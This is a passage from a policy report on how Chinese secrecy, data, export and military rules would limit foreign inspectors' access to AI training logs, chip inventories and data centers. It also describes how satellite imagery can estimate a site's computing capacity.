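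China had strong arguments for leaving open weights unrestricted. Cheung and Wang explain that publication lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. Chinese banks, ministries and armed forces can run an open model offline on their own data, and no supplier can cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run such models at a threatening scale, and the United States, which has that hardware, already has stronger models.

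On July 17, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a speech that also stressed security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading the speech as a decision in favor of open weights. He argued that the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials must have considered their risks acceptable. We can't infer from this what officials would accept from a more capable model.

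Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could well lead to one. At the time, a joint US and UK government analysis rated recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber capability.

The October draft adopts part of Chen's scheme but is more lenient toward open releases. Like Chen, the ministries single out frontier models for export control and would bar some technology from leaving China at all. But Chen wanted companies to pass a security assessment before publishing a frontier model, whereas the draft offers them an automatic license. The draft also decides which models to restrict mainly by size, computing power, rank and training data, which are poor measures of danger. A small model unusually good at breaking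 into computer systems could fall below all three thresholds. To stop its release, officials would probably have to argue that the model itself was malicious-code or vulnerability-finding technology.

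## What changes when a model or data center serves the military?

Military secrecy depends more on who ordered the work, what information went into it and where it ran than on a model's size or rank. The secrecy rules apply to particular records, so a model's original weights can stay public while a version adapted for the army becomes a state secret.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, companies and infrastructure between the civilian economy and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 2007 and notes that officials now use the term less often, though their goals have not changed. The policy does not give a company or its files any legal status. Secrecy duties begin when a company takes on a classified contract, qualifies for weapons work or runs a classified information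 system. The armed forces also have their own rules on military secrets and data.

### How military work affects a company's records

**Defense contracts.** Under the State Secrets Law, the client's classification governs what a company produces for the army, as it does for a ministry's contractor. Nanchang Hangkong University's *国防科研项目定密办法* (2015), a set of rules for defense research projects, shows how a contractor may apply this. The university uses the client's secrecy level if there is one. Otherwise the project is in principle unclassified, though a university committee can classify work that involves state secrets. Doubtful projects go into an "internal control" category, and staff may not keep the core content of these projects on computers connected to the internet. A company with similar rules might refuse to show inspectors a log even if nobody had classified it.

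The 2025 classification rules help limit how much of the work under a military contract is secret. A body that classifies a research project or a purchase must mark the specific secret points where it can identify them. An army contract for drone-control software might mark the target data and performance figures but not the underlying language model. The rules also require outsiders to get the classifying body's consent before they see the secret, so a developer cannot show an inspector its classified army work on its own authority.

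A business must pass an official review, called secrecy qualification, before it does certain kinds of classified work, including weapons research and production and the building of classified information systems. The permits a private company needs vary with the sensitivity of the contract, according to CSET's translation of *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises* (2014). The top class is for the most sensitive work, and CISTEC gives the manufacturer of the DF-4 intercontinental missile as an example.

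The weapons qualification shows that an organization is fit to handle secrets, but does not classify the files it already has. In 2017 Beijing University of Chemical Technology, a civilian university, revised its secrecy rules on classification, sensitive premises, office equipment, meetings and subcontractors with the qualification in mind (*关于印发《北京化工大学国家秘密确定、变更和解除的管理规定》等5个保密管理制度的通知*). This did not make its ordinary chemistry research secret. But officials can suspend, downgrade or revoke the qualification of an organization that breaks the rules, so a qualified AI company has a good reason to withhold records when it is unsure whether they are secret.

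State secrets must stay on classified systems, which must pass an official inspection before use and undergo regular risk assessments. Nobody may sell, give away or reuse equipment retired from a classified system until it has undergone security treatment. An operator could not simply return AI chips from a classified cluster to its commercial cloud, or let an inspector take one away for testing.

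Storing an unclassified log on such a system does not by itself make the log secret. But a foreigner would need access to the system to read it there, so the operator would have to export a checked copy instead.

The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, sets the scope of military secrets and writes the detailed secrecy rules for the army and the armed police. Article 54 of the Data Security Law also leaves the protection of military data to the Commission. No general rules for protecting that data appear to be public, so a developer can't assume that the Cyberspace Administration's security assessment would clear it for export. A ruling from the civilian secrecy administration might not settle a military case either. Foreign negotiators would probably need the Commission's agreement to any inspection that involved military records.

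### Four kinds of military use

The table gives the probable status of each item. "Unchanged" means that military use adds no secrecy, though the other regimes still apply.

| Case | Base weights | Adapted weights | Logs | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army downloads public weights | Public | Secret if they reveal classified data or a classified use | The developer's are unchanged; the army's are probably secret | The developer's is unchanged; the army's is closed |
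| A company adapts a model for the army | Unchanged | Secret if they reveal a protected point of the contract | The original log is unchanged; the adaptation log follows the contract | Only the area for classified work |
| A model is trained on classified data | Unchanged if they existed beforehand | Very probably secret | Probably secret, at least where they describe the data | The classified system and its rooms |
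| One data center hosts civilian and military work | Civilian models are unchanged | Military models follow their contracts | Civilian logs are unchanged; combined logs are probably protected | The military area, or the whole site if officials have designated it |

#### The army downloads public weights

An army unit can use an open model without a contract with the developer, who may never find out. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the military asked for comments on a project that would require DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to all run on an internal network without internet access. The article covers an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

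Military use cannot make a model's published weights secret. It also does not affect the developer's training log, which describes work the company finished before the army was involved. The army can classify the separate records it creates, which are its questions to the model, its usage logs and any copy it trains further.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Cheung and Wang note that ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models and that Alibaba has held back Qwen 3 Max. If the army wanted one of these on an isolated network, the company would have to supply a copy, probably under a contract.

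#### A company adapts a model for the army

The base weights and the adapted weights can have different legal statuses because they are separate files. Developers often store the changes from further training in a small file, called an adapter, and leave the base weights untouched. If the army classifies the adapter, an inspector can still examine the base model without learning what the army changed.

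Whether the adapted version is secret depends on the contract. A model that helps a unit write routine office documents might need no classification. One tuned to recognize a particular ship's radar signals could reveal what the navy can detect, so officials would probably protect it. If the company reused that data or those methods in its next commercial model, secrecy rules could apply to that model too, even though it was meant for civilian use.

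Withholding the adaptation log from inspectors would usually make a computing limit only slightly harder to verify. The 2.5-trillion-parameter model in the earlier export example was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Adapting it on another 1 billion tokens would take about one forty-thousandth as much computation as the original training. However, a company could label a very large training run "adaptation", so inspectors would need some way to rule that out.

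Military researchers also train models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers had trained domestic systems for defense on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Officials could still classify the weights and training logs behind these public documents.

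#### A model is trained on classified data

Cheung and Wang note that the armed forces can train an open-weight model further on classified data. If the new weights carried over the secret content, as they might after training on intelligence reports, they would be subject to derivative classification.

Officials would very probably classify the weights of a model trained on thousands of hours of classified sonar recordings. The model might not reproduce any of the recordings, and its developer could argue that it learned only general patterns, but this is hard to prove. Even if it were true, the ability to identify a submarine from its sound may be what the navy wants to hide.

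Under the 2025 rules, a matter with several secret points takes the highest classification level and longest time limit among them. By the same logic, a model trained on 10,000 confidential reports and one top-secret report could be top secret. Officials must declassify derived material once its source is declassified, but a model with thousands of sources might stay classified until the last of them is declassified.

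The training log is easier to divide into secret and non-secret parts. File names and data descriptions could reveal secrets, while the total number of chip-hours reveals little about the content. The army might still object to releasing that total because it indicates how much effort went into the project.

#### One data center hosts civilian and military work

A commercial data center does not become a military site just because it rents computing power to an army unit. The Military Installations Protection Law of 2021 covers facilities that the state uses directly for military purposes, including military information infrastructure. That description fits a data center built for the army, but not so well a commercial center with one army customer.

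Rules in force since September 2025 protect important military-industrial facilities, meaning buildings and sites for the research, production, testing and storage of important weapons, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025). The rules provide for protection zones with controlled entry and for security restrictions in the surrounding area, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary. A 2017 draft listed data centers, but only those that defense contractors used for important weapons work. Under that draft, a facility also had to appear in a catalogue approved by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. If the final rules work the same way, an entire commercial site would be protected only after a specific decision.

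The secrecy rules for computers make it somewhat easier to divide a mixed site. Classified work needs its own approved system, which the operator would normally put in a separate room or hall. Civilian customers' servers and logs could stay outside that area.

Site-wide figures are harder to separate. Suppose a data center has 12,000 AI chips, 10,000 of them in civilian halls. An inspector who knows the total and counts the civilian chips can work out that the military hall has 2,000. Electricity bills and combined job records allow similar subtraction. The army might therefore try to protect totals that contain no classified information about any particular project.

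Leaving the military hall out of the count would create a serious loophole. At the speed assumed in the earlier data-center example, 2,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 145 days, so an operator could exceed a limit of that size in a hall that inspectors could not enter. An agreement would need rules for inspecting sites that combine civilian and military work without exposing the military work.

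### Evidence from military procurement

Most of the public evidence comes from the requests for bids and award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes. These records leave out classified purchases, so they show more about ordinary use of commercial models than about training on secret data.

McFaul and colleagues studied the winners. They used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked a subset by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts and classified them by what they said about their own ownership:

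- 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, and they won 764 contracts.
- State-owned companies won fewer contracts, but theirs were worth $242.9 million in total, compared with $100.8 million for the companies without reported state ownership.
- The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a company without reported state ownership.

Many private companies do some AI work for the army, but most of the visible contracts are small. "AI-related" also covers drones, robots and data systems, so the figures don't show how many companies adapted a language model. Some of the companies probably have state ties they did not report.

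Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 army requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco et al. think the requests were unusually explicit because the army wanted to attract commercial suppliers that had not worked with it before. The documents have since gone offline.

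Open models appear often in more recent notices. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices over six months of 2025 that explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek. That is a tiny share of a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters review, published by the Taipei Times (2025), counted a dozen army tenders that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen.

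The winners were mostly private firms that build systems around DeepSeek's models. One of them, the Shanxi hardware company 100 Trust, is cleared for classified projects. This matches the case where the army uses public weights and an outside contractor integrates them. The contractor's records may become secret, but DeepSeek's do not.

There is less evidence that the leading developers work directly for the military. IANS reports that an October 2024 notice called for putting models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on a military office network where they could be adapted for local use, but it does not say who would adapt them. The House committees found that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the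 company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Public records contain a few examples of shared computing. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that most of the chip requests it reviewed were for hardware on the army's own premises, but several were for cloud services. In July 2024, one unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. That equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which a large center could supply while serving many civilian customers.

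None of these studies can show how often the army trains models on classified data, because the practice could be common inside military institutes and still hardly appear in public notices.

### Does fusion make every leading laboratory a military site?

The main argument for treating every leading laboratory as military is that the army depends heavily on civilian technology. McFaul and Bresnick observe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, and that the army is deploying those models. The government can also demand help, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support intelligence work. A foreign government worried about Chinese military power may therefore see little difference between a commercial laboratory and a military one.

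*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) argues that private AI companies are not simply instruments of the state. It draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, along with cases such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek. The state usually held a minority stake and left daily management to the company, often under its founders. When the state bought AI services, contracts and regulations tightly limited what the company could do with government data. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not reveal every channel of state influence.

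These findings make it less likely that classified data routinely ends up in commercial models. If a company isn't allowed to reuse ordinary government data freely, it is even less likely to be allowed to train its public chatbot on military files.

The narrower legal view is more convincing. The army's use of DeepSeek shows that it can benefit greatly from a model without any of the developer's records becoming secret. The law also requires separate qualifications, contracts and secrecy markings for military work, which would be unnecessary if military-civil fusion alone made a laboratory a military site. Most civilian AI work therefore probably remains outside the military secrecy system.

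This conclusion is less certain for any particular laboratory. A company with a classified contract may be forbidden to reveal that the contract exists, and the public notices would not show it. An inspector therefore could not assume that a laboratory with no military contracts in those notices had only unclassified rooms and files. The host government would have to say in advance which areas were military, and inspectors would need a way to check whether those areas hid a forbidden training run.

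A place on a US list does not determine a company's secrecy status in China either. On June 8, 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of "Chinese military companies", CISTEC reports. China called the list discriminatory and retaliated two weeks later with export and procurement restrictions on American companies. The department makes these decisions under Section 1260H of a US defense law, whose definition includes companies that contribute to military-civil fusion. The listing does not give Alibaba a Chinese secrecy qualification or classify any of its weights. A company on no US list could also hold a secret contract. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private vendors and research institutions in their sample were not under US sanctions.

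## How would training logs and chip inventories be treated?

Training logs and chip inventories could each fall into more than one legal category. A log mixes fairly harmless fields with some of the information a developer protects most closely. An inventory's status depends on its scope and detail. For example, Chinese officials publish the country's total computing capacity every quarter but forbid companies to leak the chip numbers behind it.

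### The fields of a training log

No public Chinese rule appears to classify training logs as a whole, so officials would have to judge each field in a log by what it reveals. The table assumes the developer is a leading private company that does no classified work.

| Field | Most plausible regime | What could make the treatment stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Commercial secret | Important data, if the figure reveals a key company's capacity |
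| Timestamps | Commercial secret | Combination with chip-hours, which gives the number of chips |
| Data sources | Commercial secret | Important or core data among the sources |
| Code and settings | Commercial secret, and often important data | An export license, if they contain restricted techniques |
| Checkpoints | Same as the finished weights | Same as the finished weights |
| Staff names | Personal information | Critical-infrastructure status or classified posts |

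Training code and settings are the hardest records to share. Beijing's negative list and the national standard for important data both name source code, and the settings would help a competitor repeat the training run. Both may also contain cluster techniques that the draft export catalogue would restrict.

A list of data sources is less sensitive than the data itself. But if a developer's list included core data, the developer would in effect be admitting that the draft catalogue would bar it from exporting the model.

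Checkpoints generally need the same clearances as weights, but many logs contain only a checkpoint's file name, which is much less sensitive.

Staff names fall under the Personal Information Protection Law, which is separate from the five regimes. Since March 2024, an ordinary company has not needed a security assessment to send non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year abroad. It must still inform its staff and usually needs their consent. Inspectors rarely need to know who started a run, so the developer could replace names with codes.

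A file that contains all six fields needs every clearance that any of those fields requires. A developer that stored chip-hours separately from code could share the chip-hours without disclosing the code.

### How a log can reveal an inventory

Even the chip-hours are less innocent than they look. Four numbers determine how much computation a training run performs:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

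Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. If each chip can perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, utilization is 40% and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need about 32,000 chips.

A log makes the calculation even easier because the reader doesn't need to know how fast the chips are. This run would use about 69 million chip-hours, and dividing that by the 2,160 hours in 90 days gives about 32,000 chips. This is a minimum for the whole company, which may have other chips doing other work.

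Leaving out the training dates helps hide the chip inventory, because 69 million chip-hours could come from 16,000 chips running for 180 days or 64,000 chips running for 45 days.

A training log can also hint at the type of chip used. For example, DeepSeek stated in its December 2024 technical report on V3 that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each chip. If DeepSeek had not named the chip, that speed would have suggested one in the class of Nvidia's H100. A much lower speed would have suggested a weaker chip or poor utilization.

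DeepSeek's disclosure also shows that chip-hours are not inherently secret. But it covered a fairly small cluster, and a developer with 32,000 chips might be more careful today about what it discloses.

Outsiders can estimate some of this information without seeing a training log. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that pretraining a base model takes a high-end cluster of around 10,000 cards. A company that announces a new base model therefore also suggests the minimum size of its cluster.

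If a regulator classified a company's chip total as important data, it would have to treat dated chip-hours for the company's largest training runs in much the same way, because anyone can calculate one from the other.

### What Chinese authorities publish

China is fairly open about its total computing capacity. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report an industry ministry official's figure of 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of September, up 146% in a year. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). The United States publishes no such national figure because private companies own most of its infrastructure and measure it in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times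 higher than current estimates* (2026).

The September total equals the capacity of about 2.6 million of the chips in the example above. The actual number of chips could be very different, since the total doesn't show how many are slow or old. The total is also of little help in checking compliance with a training limit. At 40% utilization, all this capacity working together would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 27 hours, but the total doesn't show whether any single operator could.

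Officials have also published a few figures about large sites. By the end of June, China had built 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerator cards each, according to Digital China Summit (2026), so together they hold more than 520,000 cards. CGTN (2026) reported in April that more than 80% of national capacity is in eight hubs.

Provinces and cities publish their own computing capacity totals. Shandong has more than 20.4 EFLOPS and 22 provincial computing centers, according to China Daily's *Intelligent computing industry reaches new heights in Shandong* (2025). Chongqing plans to have 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity available for dispatch by 2027, according to the city government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has passed 125 EFLOPS, 96% of it for AI (Lian, 2026). The city wants to become the "computing valley" of the world and spends public money to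 attract the industry, so it has good reason to keep advertising its capacity.

### What officials collect but do not publish

The government knows much more than it publishes. In *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told companies to use a national platform to register every computing center with more than 100 standard racks, as part of a survey of 2024 capacity. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, 100 racks come to 250 kilowatts. An AI chip and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so a center with about 200 chips would have to register.

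Three central bodies ordered a more detailed national census a few months later. In Shanghai's notice for it, *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), the commission asked for the number of chips at each site and the share made in China, as well as investment, capacity, rack use and power efficiency. The census covered sites that were operating, under construction or planned. Companies had to deliver stamped paper copies and a USB drive within five days.

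Officials are now automating this work. In January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automatic monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provincial-level regions and at key companies by the end of the year, CCTV reported in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026). A separate national platform for monitoring and dispatch had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS by the end of March, according to CGTN. The remaining 510,000 PFLOPS (510 EFLOPS) equals 510,000 of the example chips, enough for almost 16 simultaneous runs of the size described above. The government may know about this capacity from the census, but the platform could not have shown how it was being used.

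Officials also visit sites. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, according to the commission's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

Chinese authorities also scrutinize purchases of foreign chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance why they were buying Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits, when they could buy Chinese ones.

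The census questions are public, but companies' answers are not. Shanghai's notice forbids companies to leak or sell census data to any institution or individual, and threatens serious punishment. It doesn't call the data a state secret or a work secret. Read literally, the ban could cover a company's own return. A company could reply that the chip count in its own accounts is not census data, but few would want to rely on that argument when giving the number to a foreign inspector. Companies therefore face more legal risk than the work-secret rules alone would suggest.

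Statistics law may also prevent officials from sharing an operator's figures with inspectors. The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a survey of data resources, quotes provisions that bar anyone from disclosing survey material that identifies a respondent or lets others infer who it is. They also bar using the material for anything except statistics. If the computing census counts as a statistical survey under this law, officials could not give inspectors one operator's figures even if they were unclassified, because checking a treaty is not a statistical purpose. It is unclear from the Shanghai notice whether the census counts as one.

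### When a data center is critical infrastructure

The State Council's regulations on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, also apply to some data centers. They cover network facilities and information systems whose destruction, failure or data leaks could seriously endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. The listed fields include telecommunications, energy, transport, finance, e-government and the defense industry. AI is not listed, but the list is open-ended.

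The ministry in charge of a field writes criteria for which systems fall under the regulations, then identifies those systems and notifies their operators. The criteria consider how much the field's core business depends on a system, how much harm a failure or leak would cause, and how far the damage would spread to other fields. A data center does not qualify on size alone. A modest center that runs a bank's payments is a more likely candidate than a huge one that only trains models, because a week's outage at the training center would mostly delay a product. If a cloud center did both jobs on connected systems, its AI chips might fall under the regulations too.

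No public register of these systems appears to exist. Inspectors would have to ask the operator or the host government.

Designation has several consequences for an inspection:

- The operator must keep personal information and important data from its Chinese operations in China, and needs a security assessment to send them abroad. It cannot use the exemption for fewer than 100,000 people, so even a short list of staff names may need one.
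- It must check the backgrounds of its security chief and other key staff.
- Nobody may scan the system for vulnerabilities or carry out similar tests without official approval or authorization from the responsible ministry or the operator. Walking through a hall and counting chips would hardly count as such a test, but connecting a measuring device to the network might.

Designation as critical infrastructure doesn't make an operator's chip count secret, but a detailed hardware list could match a factor in the national standard for important data, the protection of critical infrastructure, because an attacker could use the list to choose a weak point. The list might also show whether the operator has obeyed purchasing orders, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China's May 2023 order that critical-infrastructure operators stop buying products from the American memory maker Micron.

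### Why chip counts are politically sensitive

Chinese companies and officials would have reasons to withhold chip inventories even if no legal regime clearly protected them. Most of these reasons come from the contest with the United States over chips.

An inventory could expose chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. An inspector's list of serial numbers would help investigators trace such chips to the first buyer. Since January 2026 the US government has considered license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), so those chips may have been licensed. But even a count by type would immediately raise questions about how the chips were obtained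 if it showed a large number of newer Blackwell chips.

IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the terms of H200 licenses are hard to audit once the chips are in China. An inventory of licensed chips would help Washington check compliance with those terms, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an AI inspection was also an export-control audit.

Training logs may reveal even more than chip inventories, because much of the training takes place abroad. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that companies access through offshore partners. An accurate log would include the partner and dates for these runs, which an inventory of chips in China would not show.

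US rules now make such an entry risky. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are. BIS (2026) said this requirement predated the AI export rule it had stopped enforcing. On November 19 it added a rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule counts linked data centers together and also applies when a center changes its use after buying the chips.

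The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, summed across all the chips. The example chip scores 16,000 at 16 bits, so 750 of them reach the threshold. The 32,000-chip run would have more than 40 times the threshold amount.

Centers that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so a record of a 2025 run could become evidence against the data center that hosted it. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict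 limits*). A cloud company close to that limit would not want inspectors to see its Chinese customers' logs.

**Domestic chip output.** The census records the number of chips and the share made in China, so comparing two censuses would show roughly how many Chinese chips operators had installed in between. Suppose the national total is 1 million chips, 40% of them Chinese, and a year later it is 1.5 million, 60% Chinese. The number of Chinese chips has risen by 500,000, from 400,000 to 900,000. That increase is a fair guide to how many chips domestic factories delivered, apart from stockpiles and retired chips. American officials could use it to judge whether their controls on chipmaking equipment were working.

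**Supply gaps.** An exact inventory would show which companies were short of chips, which chips they lacked and how many. A rival could use it to guess when a company's next model would arrive, and a foreign government could see where new restrictions would hurt most. The shortage itself is already public. Tencent's president said the company had long wanted to buy AI chips but could not, China Securities Journal (2026) reports, and its capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese ones last year.

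A chip inventory would show who had followed Beijing's guidance against using Nvidia chips and how dependent China remained on a supplier it was trying to replace. Chinese officials have discouraged the use of these chips, though many developers still want them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, according to Reuters, authorities told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. According to IST, Beijing can also approve imports selectively or require companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of approval.

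Operators are also accountable to their own government for these numbers. Shanghai's notice makes each company responsible for the accuracy of the figures it submits and does not normally allow corrections. If a foreign inspector counted more Nvidia chips than a company had reported, the company would be in trouble with the Chinese authorities.

These concerns apply mainly to the chips' types, serial numbers, suppliers and addresses. The number of chips alone reveals little by comparison. The government readily announces rapid growth, and Graylin and colleagues describe how Huawei showed its new 8,192-chip system at a public conference in 2026.

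### One site, one company and the whole country

An inventory that covers more sites contains more of these details. The table shows the probable status of inventories at each level, assuming the figures are unpublished and civilian unless noted otherwise.

| Item | What it reveals | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count at one site | The largest run possible there | Commercial secret |
| Itemized list for one site | Chip types, suppliers and perhaps layout | Commercial secret; possibly important data at a critical-infrastructure site |
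| Company total | Training capacity and dependence on foreign chips | Commercial secret; plausibly important data for a leading developer |
| National total | Growth of the industry | Public |
| National list by site | Location of most large facilities, supply gaps and, over time, domestic output | Work secret if the state compiles it; probably a state secret if it is precise |

The national total is public, but the company figures behind it are not, and the total hides them. The aggregation clause in the State Secrets Law is aimed at lists that put separate figures side by side, which keep each figure readable and make them easier to compare.

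If a single company's chip inventory were reclassified, it would most likely go from commercial secret to important data. A leading developer's full inventory, broken down by site and chip type, fits the national standard's factor on key companies' trade secrets reasonably well, but a small cloud provider's does not.

A chip inventory would probably become a state secret once it identified most of the large sites by location and capacity. A short list would be enough, because the addresses of the 52 facilities with more than 10,000 cards would give a foreign military most of what it would want from a list of thousands. Officials might accept a version that gave only provinces and rounded totals, since many local governments already publish something similar.

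A detailed civilian list could also reveal computing capacity that it leaves out. For example, the listed sites might add up to 2,400 EFLOPS when the published total is 2,592. The remaining 192 EFLOPS, equal to 192,000 of the example chips, might be military or unregistered capacity, or a difference in counting methods. Officials have not explained whether the published total includes military computing, but they would have to consider this before releasing both figures.

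If inspectors collected chip inventories from one company after another, each with the owner's consent and the necessary approvals, they would eventually have a national list. Because there is no fixed threshold at which combined data becomes sensitive, Chinese officials could approve the first ten inventories and object to the eleventh.

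## What can be checked without any protected record?

Foreign researchers already keep a list of large Chinese data centers without using any operator's inventory. They rely on satellite images, estimates of chip sales, and what companies and local governments publish. A verifier could also test the AI models themselves, which wouldn't require secret files from the Chinese side either.

### Counting cooling units from orbit

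Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how analysts get from that equipment to a number of chips:

1. They find a site through news, company statements or satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data center from a warehouse.
2. They count the cooling units and fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove.
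3. They convert that into IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment.
4. They divide IT power by what each chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner could have bought by the time the building opened.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Four of its buildings have enough dense cooling for 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry for the site, reduces this to 170 MW because one building is not yet running and operators in the area reportedly fill only about 76% of their racks. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips match the peak speed of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90%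 confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

That range is wide, but it may be good enough. An H100 is about as fast as the example chip in the training-log calculation, so at 40% utilization Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. It would need 80 days at the bottom of the range and 21 days at the top, so in either case it could exceed a limit of that size within three months.

Epoch AI says its cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two, but expects it to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. That expectation is probably optimistic, because Epoch tuned the model on the same data it used to measure the errors. It once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the method gave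 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts.

Images can also test an official statement. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation considers visible-light images better for following construction at a known site than for finding a new one.

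### Heat and power supply

A finished building may still be empty, so at Horinger the analysts looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for the colored blurs that moving fans leave in images. Scher and Thiergart note that a data center in constant use may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, so thermal images could provide more direct evidence.

In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat at the cooling systems and substations. The site reportedly uses 700 MW, but it mines bitcoin, and an inspector couldn't tell from heat alone that it wasn't training AI. Fortune (2026) reports criticism that much of the warming near new data centers comes from putting any building on open land, so surface temperature can mislead in that way too. The Federation lists thermal imaging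 as a subject for future research, and there doesn't yet seem to be a tested way to estimate the number of chips from such an image.

The size of a substation provides a separate estimate of a site's power. At Colossus, the local utility had said one substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it would supply another 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. This method estimates a site's maximum supply, not its consumption, and a substation may also serve other customers nearby.

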